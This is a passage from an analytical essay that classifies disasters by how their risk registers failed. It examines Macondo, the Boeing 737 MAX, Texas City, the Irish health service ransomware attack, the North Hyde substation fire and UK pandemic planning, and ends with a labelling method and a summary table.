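| Make a spacer fluid from surplus sealing material | The thick fluid could block a narrow line and disguise the pressure during a later test |
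| Replace heavy drilling mud with seawater before setting another cement plug | The mud's weight had been holding back the oil and gas |

BOEMRE listed seven such decisions, including some of the same ones. All seven cost BP less and took less rig time than the alternative, and the investigators judged that five clearly added risk. They found no statement that anyone had knowingly traded safety for money, and no sign that anyone had put these decisions through the formal risk assessments BP had available. A BP engineer wrote in an email about the centralizers, "who cares, it's done, end of story". He added that a colleague was right about the "risk/reward equation", but BOEMRE found no such calculation.

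The two investigations differ on whether the team broke BP's rules. BOEMRE says that BP's procedure for managing changes required a risk analysis of the new spacer fluid and of the decision to skip the log. The Commission's lawyers read the procedure as covering only departures from the approved well design, which would leave out many of the steps for closing the well. Either the team ignored a good rule, or the rule didn't cover the work where the team was improvising most. Three days before the blowout, BP's wells team leader passed on the complaint that his site leaders were "flying by the seat of our pants".

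The risks these decisions created count as absent from the register, even if each could also be treated as a reason to raise the likelihood of a blowout in the existing well control entry. An engineer who followed up that entry in June 2009 would have examined the well as BP then planned it, and couldn't have found a spacer fluid that nobody had yet thought of using. The varnish plant's pump, which a contractor installed a month after the yearly review, was absent for the same reason. Macondo's register therefore failed in two ways, with an old hazard scored too low and newer ones never entered.

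### Boeing's automatic trim system

In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta. Less than five months later another crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia. The accidents killed all 346 people on board the two planes. In both, false readings from a sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they made the nose tend to rise. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

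An aircraft manufacturer's counterpart to a risk register is the functional hazard assessment, which lists ways a system can fail and rates the severity of each. The ratings, "minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic", determine how much protection the manufacturer must build into the equipment, crew procedures and training. After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the MCAS entries and reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't, up to the limit of its control over the aircraft, and rated it "major". Boeing used that rating for a remote event that could reduce control or give the crew more work.

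That class depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would trim the aircraft back at once and, if the problem continued, follow a memorized procedure to switch off the stabilizer's electric motor. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models.

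MCAS's hazard class depended heavily on how pilots were assumed to respond, as an invented failure rate shows. If MCAS activated wrongly once in 100,000 flights and every crew coped, the result would be some extra work. If one crew in ten didn't cope, the same fault would crash an aircraft once in a million flights.

Boeing tested pilots' response to MCAS in a flight simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it. Its engineers did not simulate the failed sensor, because they wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause. In a real failure, the sensor's false reading also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on the accident flights therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, while Boeing's test pilots had only one.

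The NTSB compared the assumptions with three flights on which the sensor gave false readings. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the first flight, a Lion Air crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the motor. He switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again and flew on by hand. The next day, in the same aircraft with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots fully countered all but the last few movements. On the third flight, the Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. They seem to have switched it on again about half a minute before the crash.

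Nobody had this comparison when Boeing assigned the class, so evidence that the original score was unreasonable has to come from earlier documents. In 1996 an FAA team reported that the variety of warnings in some aircraft made it hard for crews to tell which failure was primary. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry found that the available methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers.

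One slow response doesn't establish how most pilots would behave, and the report comes from the committee's Democratic majority staff, who are severe on Boeing throughout. But a result two classes worse than the official one was a good reason to run more tests, and Boeing could have added the sensor failure to the simulation using existing methods. Boeing scored the hazard too low, given the evidence available with ordinary effort. It could fairly say that it had followed the guidance, which shows that the guidance was weak too.

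In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. The stabilizer produces less force at low airspeed, so MCAS needed the authority to move it further. According to an NTSB footnote, Boeing reassessed the hazard by having pilots try the revised system in a motion simulator, and kept its class at "major". Boeing had kept the same assumption about what a failure would be like in the cockpit, so the reassessment was unlikely to expose the error. After the crashes, the FAA (2021) listed the system's trim authority as a separate safety issue, alongside its repeated commands, its reliance on a single sensor and the crew's recognition and response.

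The way Boeing presented MCAS also made outsiders less likely to challenge its hazard class. At a 2013 meeting, employees worried that emphasizing a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The House committee concedes that this was technically accurate and that Boeing did give the FAA information about MCAS, sometimes describing it as new. But a joint review by several aviation authorities found that disconnected groups within the FAA had received the information in fragments, which made the system's implications hard to recognize.

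### How the scores came out too low

The Macondo team chose the wrong category, an error that accurate cost estimates would not have corrected. Scoring each hazard in every category and keeping the highest score would have prevented it. BP knew the problem extended beyond this well. Its Gulf drilling unit wrote in a draft plan that in many cases "major hazard and accident risks are not included in register".

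An **untested assumption** can make many scores wrong. Boeing relied on the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, so the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers recheck every other type of large passenger aircraft the agency had certified. Such assumptions are hard to notice because they seem too obvious to write down. The people assessing the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, for example, assumed it was safe because it had been in service for decades.

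The simplest failure at Macondo was a **score not revisited after a change**. The team stopped using the register while the well kept changing. BP also required a formal risk assessment for changes of personnel, but before a replacement site leader took charge on the rig, his predecessor sent him only a short email, four days before the blowout. Boeing's case is harder to guard against because Boeing did reopen its assessment, which would have satisfied a rule requiring review after every change.

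The Macondo team also **relied on safeguards that did not work**. It listed uncertainty about the pressure underground, which could lead to a kick, but rated the risk "medium" because it expected the crew to control a kick. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no analysis showing that the well control safeguards were effective. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, a kick went undetected on the same rig for about half an hour. Although this directly tested the safeguard, BP did not investigate the delay or rely less on the crew when rating the risk.

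For MCAS, the safeguard was the pilots. In the same month that Boeing decided to extend the system, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing's chief executive later said the company had wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with system details. But Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew that had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of the ordinary speed trim system, which also moves the stabilizer automatically.

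## Hazards rated serious and left in place

At the varnish plant, a score of 12 means the owners have to act. But the row looks complete once someone writes an action in the measures column, and the pump can stay as dangerous as before for years.

Sometimes the risk owner can't pay for the measure that would reduce the risk. For example, a maintenance manager might ask for a vapour detector every year, and the directors might refuse each time.

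Sometimes the measure is only a plan to learn more. "Commission a study of vapour detection" can have an owner, a budget and a finish date, so it would pass most checks on a treatment plan. But a study doesn't stop a fire, so the residual risk should stay at 12 until someone has installed and tested a detector. Exercises have the same weakness. British planners left lessons from their pandemic exercises unimplemented before 2020.

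Managers also postpone deadlines. With an expected 0.02 fires a year, delaying the detector by one year carries about a 2% chance of a fire, which a busy manager might reasonably accept. Five such delays bring the chance to nearly 10%, without anyone having decided to accept that total risk. If the manager overwrites the old date each time, the register always shows a deadline a few months away, and an auditor can only spot the pattern by comparing old copies.

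Finally, the directors may decide to live with the risk.

### Accepting a risk and neglecting it

Accepting a risk can be the right choice. Suppose a fire at the varnish plant would cost $3 million. Without a detector, the expected loss is 0.02 × $3 million, or $60,000 a year. With one, it falls to 0.0004 × $3 million, or $1,200 a year. A second detector costing $10,000 a year could save at most $1,200 a year, so the directors could sensibly turn it down on these figures. If they turned down the first detector at $10,000 a year, they would save that amount but add $58,800 a year to the expected loss, before counting any deaths.

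After a fire, it can be hard to tell whether managers decided not to fix a hazard or forgot to, and they have a motive to describe neglect as a decision. The best evidence is a record from before the fire. It should name a person with the authority to accept the risk, and give the date, the risk score that person saw, the options they rejected, what those options would have cost and why they rejected them. It should also say when the decision expires or what would reopen it, because the risk may grow. In a case of neglect, an auditor is more likely to find an overdue action and no recorded decision about it.

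An auditor can use such a record to work out whom to talk to, although it doesn't prove that the decision was wise. If the directors refused the detector, reminding the maintenance manager that it is overdue won't help.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They overfilled a distillation tower, and the excess ran into a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting such releases. The drum's stack opened to the air. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) calculated that about 7,600 gallons of flammable liquid came out of the stack in just under two minutes. An idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All those killed were in or near work trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

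Managers had known for years that the refinery was in bad condition. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces their warnings to 2002, when a new site director found the equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". It recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, mostly for infrastructure such as storage tanks, docks and utilities. For the process units, one of which later exploded, it recommended a further study to determine what was needed, but BP never carried out that study.

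A second internal analysis, in October 2002, attributed the refinery's condition to a decade of cuts. Maintenance spending had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999. Also in October 2002, BP's vice-president for refining told managers that the business was financially in "crisis mode". Around then, Texas City's managers decided to keep the blowdown drums.

In 2003 the part of the refinery that included the octane unit scored below the minimum on 22 of 24 elements of a maintenance review. An audit that September found the condition of the refinery's equipment "poor". The auditors also criticized a "checkbook mentality", in which managers set budgets too small for the risks they had identified and then spent only the money they had. The site leader was disappointed because "many things have shown up before". Managers responded to the finding about the equipment by pointing to measures in the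 2005 budget, which was more than a year away.

BP's internal auditors in London then compared 35 of the 2003 audits from across the company, including this one. They reported in March 2004 that risk assessments were "often incomplete", that business units did not understand or address major hazards, and that leaders weren't focused on finishing the actions earlier audits had called for. The chief executive of refining and marketing responded by telling managers to check compliance with BP's "Golden Rules". These mostly covered the safety of individual workers, for example when working at heights or entering confined spaces, and following them would not have prevented petrol from escaping from a tower.

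In July 2004 the site's managers gave the same chief executive something close to a formal acceptance of risk. They wrote that they had chosen to rely where possible "on more people-dependent and operational controls" instead of new hardware. They said this would save capital but require staff to work "within the shrinking margin for human error", so the strategy needed investment in people to succeed. The document includes the alternative, the reason and the drawback, which is much of what a record of acceptance needs. However, the managers described the added risk as one to "compliance and operating expenses", much as the Macondo team later listed a well control problem under cost.

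BP also failed to make the investment the strategy depended on. A hazard review in 2003 had recommended a second control board operator during startups. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP never acted on this and instead gave the one remaining operator a third unit to run. By the day of the explosion, the octane unit's operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the chief executive had not accepted these staffing conditions in July.

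The site was also completing a smaller share of its process safety actions, down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The process safety manager said the share had been falling since 2003, when BP stopped counting it towards bonuses. At the end of 2004, the site had completed 33% of the actions arising from incident investigations. One unfinished action, proposed in 1994 after two serious incidents, was to review whether the octane unit's blowdown system was adequate.

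Late in 2004, the consultancy Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees of BP's Texas City refinery and interviewed 112. In January 2005 it reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said people believed BP rewarded production and budget compliance "before anything else". The site's leader accepted the findings. A vice-president responsible for refinery safety later told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that senior executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

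While the survey was under way, BP's refining leadership asked for a 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The site's leader argued that this was too deep for a plant in that condition, and won back less than half of the cut. In February 2005 his managers presented the survey's main findings to two visiting vice-presidents and asked for another $41 million of the cuts to be restored in the 2006 budget.

The site's health and safety plan for 2005, dated 15 March, listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months." The explosion happened eight days later. That entry states only a consequence, which UK government guidance warns against, and would not by itself have led anyone to the tower. But the plan also listed the inspection of safety-critical instruments as a key risk. Following that up would have led to the tower's level transmitter, which managers knew was faulty before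 the startup and had not repaired. The hazard was therefore unmitigated in the site's plan, but underscored (rated too low) in the unit's own hazard analysis, where someone had marked overfilling the tower as not credible.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that cost had discouraged managers at BP's Texas City refinery from replacing the blowdown drum with a flare, which burns off flammable releases and would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. BP denied that spending was a critical factor in the explosion. Some evidence supported BP, as the refinery's maintenance spending rose by 33% over 2003 and 2004, and industry benchmarks showed that it was higher than at refineries of similar size and complexity. But the Board found that a significant part of the increase went on unplanned shutdowns and breakdowns.

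BP's denial is more persuasive against the claim that a bigger budget would have been enough. Executives could have spent much more without changing the drum, because the refinery's improvement programmes after 2002 focused mostly on docks, tanks and utilities, and executives judged safety by how often workers were injured.

### The Irish health service

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services, had a clearer entry for its hazard than BP did. On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of its data with Conti ransomware. The HSE switched off all its IT systems, and many staff went back to pen and paper. The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. The attackers released a decryption key six days later, but recovery took more than four months.

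The HSE does not appear to have scored its cybersecurity risk too low before the Conti attack. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned from PwC, reports that the corporate risk register had rated cybersecurity a "High" risk since the first quarter of 2019. At the time of the attack, the risk's score was 16, based on a likelihood of 4, which meant a 75% probability, and a "Major" impact.

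A board committee reviewed the risk with managers in September 2020, and the managers then revised their plan for reducing it. Several of the new actions weren't due until after the attack. PwC judged that the ones they had already completed "did not materially impact the risk".

The HSE's defences were weak. It relied on a single antivirus product that nobody monitored properly, and the computer through which the attackers got in had not had an antivirus update for more than a year. More than 30,000 machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in January 2020. The national health network had few internal barriers, so an intruder in one hospital could reach others. About 15 people, two of them students, worked in cybersecurity for an organization with over 70,000 devices. The HSE's IT budget for 2021 was €202 million, less than 1% of its total budget of nearly €22 billion.

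The attackers spent eight weeks inside the network before they set off the ransomware. The day before they set it off, the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about threats that the software had detected and nobody had dealt with. That same day, one hospital and the Department of Health blocked attacks on their own networks, which suggests that a prompt response could have prevented much of the damage.

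The HSE had never defined how much cyber risk it was willing to run, so the committee had nothing to compare the rating of 16 with. PwC also found that nobody had fully explained to the board how exposed the organization was, so the board cannot be said to have accepted the risk. "Neglect" is a little harsh for people who reviewed the entry every quarter during a pandemic and, shortly before the attack, approved recruiting 300 more IT staff. Still, known weaknesses had lasted for years, as they had at Equifax, the US credit bureau that hackers breached in 2017. The HSE had last updated its IT security policy in 2014.

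One reason the risk remained was that no single senior person was responsible for cybersecurity. The interim chief information officer had little practical authority over the hospitals and other bodies that shared the network. The people who attended the quarterly reviews could update the risk score, but none of them could reduce the risk.

### The substation that shut Heathrow

Late on 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at National Grid Electricity Transmission's North Hyde substation in west London. The fire damaged the transformer next to it, which then tripped and cut off the third. More than 71,000 customers lost power. Heathrow Airport lost one of its three supply points, and no flights operated there until about 6pm the next day, according to Hello Rayo's *Heathrow shutdown*.

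The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand on Britain's grid, investigated at the request of the government and the energy regulator, Ofgem. NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) traces the fire to a bushing, an insulated fitting that carries a high-voltage connection into the transformer. Moisture had most likely got into the bushing and caused a short circuit.

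National Grid had evidence of this nearly seven years earlier. In July 2018, an oil sample from the bushing gave a moisture reading in the worst category, which, under the company's guidance, indicated "an imminent fault". The transformer should then have stayed out of service until engineers had replaced the bushing or taken other precautions. Staff recorded the reading in the company's online system, but nobody took the required action. When National Grid issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling in 2020, it didn't ask anyone to review old results.

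The company also kept postponing the transformer's basic maintenance.

| Planned date | Why it didn't happen |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | National Grid gave priority to higher-risk work |
| October 2022 | The neighbouring transformer developed a problem |
| September 2024 | A defect at another substation meant that North Hyde had to stay in service |
| May 2025 | National Grid moved the work to November 2025 to make better use of its staff and equipment, and the fire came first |

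Each of these reasons is defensible. Basic maintenance didn't include sampling the oil in the bushings, but NESO points out that engineers could have taken a sample while the transformer was switched off. National Grid treated the delay itself as a risk. From December 2022 it required surveys every three months for radio interference and unusual heat, which might have detected the effects of moisture. The December 2024 survey raised no concerns, and the next was due three days after the fire began.

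The decision to postpone the maintenance was therefore documented and came with precautions, but nobody decided to leave the bushing in place, which was neglect. That neglect also undermined the decision to postpone, because whoever judged the delay tolerable had apparently not considered the 2018 reading. The problem was not visible in National Grid's overall figures. Its target was to keep 85% of its equipment within the normal maintenance cycle, and in May 2025 the figure for transformers was 87%.

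The substation's fire suppression system had been out of order since at least 2022. In July 2024, a fire risk assessor wrote that a transformer fire there "would not be suitably suppressed", and National Grid opened a high-priority action to repair the pump. The action was still open when the fire broke out. NESO couldn't establish whether a working system would have helped, and National Grid thought the failure was so explosive that the system probably couldn't have suppressed the fire.

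National Grid's corporate risk register included loss of supply, and the company also listed fires at operational sites as a risk. But it did not assess each site as a whole, and no regulation specifically required it to. Nobody had to consider the overdue maintenance, the broken fire suppression and Heathrow's dependence on North Hyde together. Gulf News' *Heathrow power outage was due to equipment issue known for years* reports that Ofgem opened an investigation after the review came out.

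Heathrow's managers knew that a power cut could "greatly impact operations", and in their risk register they rated the total loss of one supply point as a high-impact, low-probability event. They had a plan to reroute power from the other two points, which they expected to take 10 to 12 hours. The register also listed a new high-voltage ring that could have shortened this time, but they had not fully explored the idea or built the ring. NESO concluded that the airport knew about the risk and had accepted it.

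Heathrow's decision comes closer to a reasoned acceptance of risk than anything at Texas City or the HSE. The low likelihood rating was fair given the grid's general record, because the last fire in a working transformer of this type on National Grid's network had been in 2013. The rerouting took about as long as Heathrow had said it would, and much of the closure was residual risk that the airport had chosen to accept.

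It is less clear that Heathrow's leaders understood the risk. A review that Heathrow commissioned afterwards, quoted by NESO, found that the possible length of an outage and its precise effects were "less well-known by those outside the technical team". The airport had practised for other power cuts but apparently never for the sudden loss of one supply point. The electricity companies told NESO that they hadn't known how such a loss could affect the airport.

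## Disasters that fit more than one type

The 2025 fire at the North Hyde substation fits one type based on National Grid's records and another based on Heathrow's risk register, because the grid company had neglected a fault while the airport had accepted the risk of a power cut. Britain's pandemic preparations are harder to categorise because they could fit any of the three types, depending on how broadly one reads the entries in the government's last classified risk assessment before Covid-19.

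### Two entries for disease

Until 2019 the Cabinet Office kept two classified assessments, one for emergencies inside the UK over five years and one for wider threats to national security over twenty. It then merged them into a single National Security Risk Assessment. For each risk, one government department gathered the evidence and wrote the scenario. The Department of Health owned both entries on human epidemics.

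Pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2005 until just before Covid-19, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (July 2024). When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of occurring in any year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. At 3% a year, the chance over five years is about 14%.

Officials had based the 3% likelihood on the three flu pandemics of the twentieth century. But the worst case resembled the 1918 pandemic, according to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019), and milder pandemics were more likely. The briefing had paired the likelihood of any flu pandemic with the severity of an exceptionally bad one, which if anything exaggerated the risk.

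The other entry covered emerging infectious diseases, which are new or newly recognized. Officials based it mainly on two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. SARS infected more than 8,000 people before health authorities contained it in early 2004. MERS appeared in 2012 and had killed about 35% of people with confirmed infections. In 2014, officials assumed 2,000 cases and a fatality rate of up to 10%, or at most 200 deaths. The Inquiry later released that assessment as the Department of Health's *Emerging infectious diseases* (2024). Officials revised the figures in 2016, in the department's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2024), and again in its *Risk assessment template* (2018), a scoring form for the next assessment.

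| Document | Deaths from an emerging disease | People ill | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 assessment | Up to 200 | 2,000 | SARS |
| 2016 assessment | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 | SARS and insect-borne disease |
| 2017 public register | Up to 100 | Several thousand | None given |
| 2018 scoring form | 40 to 70 | 200 | MERS in South Korea, 2015 |
| 2019 assessment | 200 | 2,000 | MERS and SARS |

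The 2019 assessment allowed for 820,000 deaths from flu, about 4,000 times as many as from an emerging disease. Most of the gap came from how many people officials expected to fall ill. They assumed that hospitals and contact tracers would stop an emerging disease after a few thousand cases at most. For flu they assumed the opposite. The Cabinet Office (2024) said the 2016 worst case "assumes countermeasures are not effective".

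Officials had therefore scored flu before counting any measures and emerging diseases after counting them, then plotted both on the same matrix. If they had dropped the assumption of containment and supposed that one person in a hundred would catch a disease as deadly as the one in the 2014 scenario, they would have estimated about 65,000 deaths in a population of about 65 million.

The likelihood scores look copied from one edition to the next. In 2014 officials gave emerging diseases a 3, meaning a chance between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over five years. In 2016 they put a 4 at the top of the sheet but argued for a 3 in the text. By 2018 the form used a two-year period, and officials again entered a 3, but their explanation still referred to five years. The same range over two years implies an annual chance two and a half times as high, and there is no sign in the form that officials meant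 to raise it.

The entry gave many diseases a single score, which also hid the more likely ones. Modellers had told the department in 2014 that an outbreak spread by insects or other animals had a chance of between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 over five years, above the entry's whole range. In 2019 the Cabinet Office admitted that choosing one scenario for a group of risks "can mask cumulative risk", though its example was livestock disease.

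### Three readings of the same record

The Inquiry's conclusion comes closest to calling the hazard absent. Planners had no entry for a pandemic caused by anything other than flu. The Inquiry called this a "fundamental error" by the Department of Health and Social Care and the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments. Planners following the flu entry would have stockpiled medicines, some of them specific to flu, and prepared for a huge number of deaths. If they had followed the emerging disease entry, they would have prepared contact tracers, protective equipment and quarantine for a small outbreak. Nobody following either entry alone would have prepared to test and trace a whole population.

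The right plan would have applied the measures from one entry at the scale described in the other. The reviewers at Oroville Dam had similarly listed the parts of the 2017 emergency but not the connection between them.

The record also reads as underscored. In the 2019 entry for emerging diseases, officials described "an emerging respiratory coronavirus infection" that would start in another country and reach Britain before anyone identified it. They wrote that it might be part of a global outbreak, as SARS had been. This fairly describes Covid-19 apart from its size, and officials gave it an impact score of 3 out of 5.

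Finally, one can class Covid-19 as an unmitigated risk. By 2019 the Cabinet Office was calling its top disease risk an "influenza-type pandemic" and scoring its impact at 5. Officials assumed that this scenario represented pandemics in general. If they were right, the register covered Covid-19 and gave it the highest possible impact score, and the failure was in the mitigation that should have followed.

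There is plenty of evidence for that failure. Hancock told the Inquiry that planners had assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and had not mentioned anything that might prevent it. In October 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the assessment only "variably" to decide on prevention. He raised the point twice more in 2014, and later told the Inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record". Planners also did not implement lessons from their own pandemic exercises.

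Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly claimed that the department had a national plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans belonging to two public health agencies, and it was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. The Cabinet Office wrote in the 2017 public register that "contingency plans exist for many emerging infectious diseases". This case resembles the varnish plant's switched-off detector, except that the national plan may never have existed.

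The five flaws the Inquiry lists in the assessments don't all belong to one type either. Relying on a single scenario left other pandemics unlisted or understated. Planners failed to mitigate the risk when they prepared to cope with a disease instead of stopping it, and when they didn't connect the assessment with a plan. They also gave too little weight to poverty and long-term ill health, which make an epidemic deadlier, so they may have scored even flu too low for some groups.

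The remaining flaw was that planners neglected how one emergency, or the response to it, can cause others. For example, nobody had assessed the risks of a lockdown, so that hazard was clearly absent. In April 2022 a government board called the omission a significant gap, noting that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

### What settles the label

Whether a risk counts as absent depends mostly on how broad an entry can be and still count as covering it. If only an entry headed "Covid-19" counted, every new disease would be absent from every register. At the other extreme, the Welsh Government's 2019 corporate register grouped all civil emergencies under "disruption event". If that entry counts, no civil emergency was absent, but the entry would not have led anyone using the register to consider a virus.

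The test used for the varnish plant gives a usable answer if we apply it to the scenario as well as the title. Someone following up the flu entry would have investigated new strains of flu, while someone following up the emerging disease entry would have asked how a new respiratory coronavirus spreads and what would happen if tracing failed, which was the source of the danger. The emerging disease entry therefore covered the hazard, and the remaining question is whether its score was defensible.

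Officials had some good arguments for focusing on flu. Experts throughout the Western world considered flu the greatest danger. Health authorities had contained SARS, and MERS had not spread in a sustained way outside hospitals and households. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios.

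But the department's own files contained evidence against the score. On the 2016 sheet, officials called sustained spread unlikely, but then wrote that a respiratory pathogen "could spread widely". The only worse alternative they gave was the Black Death, which they estimated had killed around 60% of Europe's population, so the sheet included nothing between 1,000 deaths and deaths on that scale. On the 2018 form, they acknowledged that sustained transmission of an emerging airborne disease was possible, but still entered 40 to 70 deaths.

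According to the Inquiry, an expert committee advised the Department of Health in February 2013 that an emerging disease was "likely", but that no further estimate of likelihood or impact could yet be suggested. On the 2014 sheet, the department stated that the same committee had endorsed its figures. Both accounts may be true if the committee accepted SARS as an illustration, but that would be weak support for using it as a worst case.

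Leaving out a coronavirus pandemic also seems inconsistent with the government's rules for what to include. In 2014 and 2016, planners could exclude a scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. Two new coronaviruses had infected people in the fourteen years to 2016, or about 0.7 every five years. At that rate, a coronavirus pandemic would fall below the cutoff only if fewer than about 1 in 14,000 new coronaviruses could cause one. The calculation is rough, but two viruses were too few to justify confidence that the proportion was that low. Officials more likely left the scenario out because they thought the flu scenario would cover it.

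The likelihood score of 3 may have been reasonable for the small outbreak the assessors had in mind. But the severity score was too low for a worst case, so the hazard was underscored.

The label also depends on whose register one reads. In its register for 2018/19, Northern Ireland's Department of Health warned that health and social care might be unable to respond to an emergency because of "inadequate planning and preparedness". It took too little action, and the Inquiry heard that it lacked the resources. For the department, the pandemic was therefore an unmitigated hazard. For most US companies that reported their risks in 2018, the same pandemic was an absent hazard, because they left out epidemic disease.

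A single government can give the same risk different scores. In 2016 one government's classified assessment allowed for 101 to 1,000 deaths from an emerging disease, but the maximum it gave the public a year later was 100.

The **date** of the assessment can change the label in either direction. Failure of the Oroville chute was absent from the 2009 review and underscored in the 2014 one. In Wales, the 2014 corporate register mentioned pandemic flu as an example of the hazards facing the country, but the 2019 edition did not specifically consider it. The Welsh Government's recorded risk scores implied that it had become better able to cope with a pandemic, but its top official later conceded that the scores should have been higher.

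### Choosing a primary and a secondary label

These rules keep two readers of the same record from choosing whichever label suits them:

1. Take the register used by the people who could have ordered or paid for the missing measure, in its last version before the event.
2. Find the entry whose scenario comes closest to the hazard, and check its coverage, score and measures in that order. The first failure gives the primary label.
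3. Suppose someone had corrected that failure. If another documented failure would have remained, in this register or a related one, it gives the secondary label.
4. Rely only on documents dated before the event. A later inquiry can supply copies of them, but its opinion of a score is not evidence about what people knew.

The primary label for Covid-19 in the UK is "underscored", for the reasons above. The secondary label is "unmitigated", because a higher score would probably not have been enough. Flu already had the highest impact score, yet planners had no strategy for stopping its spread.

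The Inquiry calls the same failure an "absence", partly because it defines the term differently. It was looking for a pandemic-sized scenario, which did not exist, whereas under the rules an entry counts if it would have led someone to the hazard. Anyone who thinks the emerging disease entry would not have led people to consider anything larger than a hospital outbreak would classify the failure as absent. The same argument applies to Macondo's well control entry.

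| Disaster | Register | Primary label | Secondary label | Deciding document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longford gas plant, 1998 | Esso's hazard studies | Absent | None | Plan for a study that Esso never carried out |
| Texas City refinery, 2005 | Site safety plan, March 2005 | Unmitigated | Underscored, in the unit's hazard analysis | The plan, with instrument inspection as a key risk |
| Nimrod aircraft, 2006 | The aircraft's safety case | Underscored | None | The safety case |
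| Volcanic ash, 2010 | UK public risk register | Absent | None | The 2010 edition |
| Macondo well, 2010 | The well's risk spreadsheet | Underscored | Absent, for risks created during drilling | BP's 2008 procedure naming blowouts as major accidents |
| Oroville Dam, 2017 | 2014 failure mode review | Underscored | Absent, for the link between the two spillways | 1970 map of the foundations |
| Equifax breach, 2017 | Internal records of software weaknesses | Unmitigated | None | Internal audit of software patching |
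| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Functional hazard assessment | Underscored | None | A test pilot's slow response in a simulator |
| Covid-19, UK government | 2019 National Security Risk Assessment | Underscored | Unmitigated | 2016 sheet conceding that a respiratory disease could spread widely |
| Covid-19, US companies | Annual reports filed in 2018 | Absent from most | None | The reports |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Corporate risk register | Unmitigated | None | The entry scored 16 |
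| North Hyde fire, 2025 | National Grid's records | Unmitigated | Absent, for the site as a whole | July 2018 oil sample |
| Heathrow closure, 2025 | The airport's risk register | None: accepted risk | None | The entry for losing one supply point |

The table does not show how common each type is, because it covers well-documented disasters whose investigators had reason to look for a failure. The secondary labels are more informative. The second label is "absent" for Macondo, Oroville and North Hyde. In all three, the people keeping the register had listed the basic hazard but missed a combination of hazards or a late change, so an auditor who only checked that every familiar hazard had a row would have found nothing wrong.

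### What the government changed

Each label suggests a different repair, and the British government has tried all three. An absent hazard needs a new entry in the register, an underscored one needs a new estimate, and an unmitigated one needs money or someone with the authority to act.

The UK government's 2022 assessment included more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, which the Inquiry welcomed but called a work in progress. In January 2025 the government agreed that planners should not rely on a single worst case, and said departments now had to produce several scenarios for each risk (UK Government, 2025). But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general emergency capabilities. It also promised to state the assumptions behind each assessment more consistently, which should make it easier to notice when officials have scored one disease before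 accounting for mitigation and another after.

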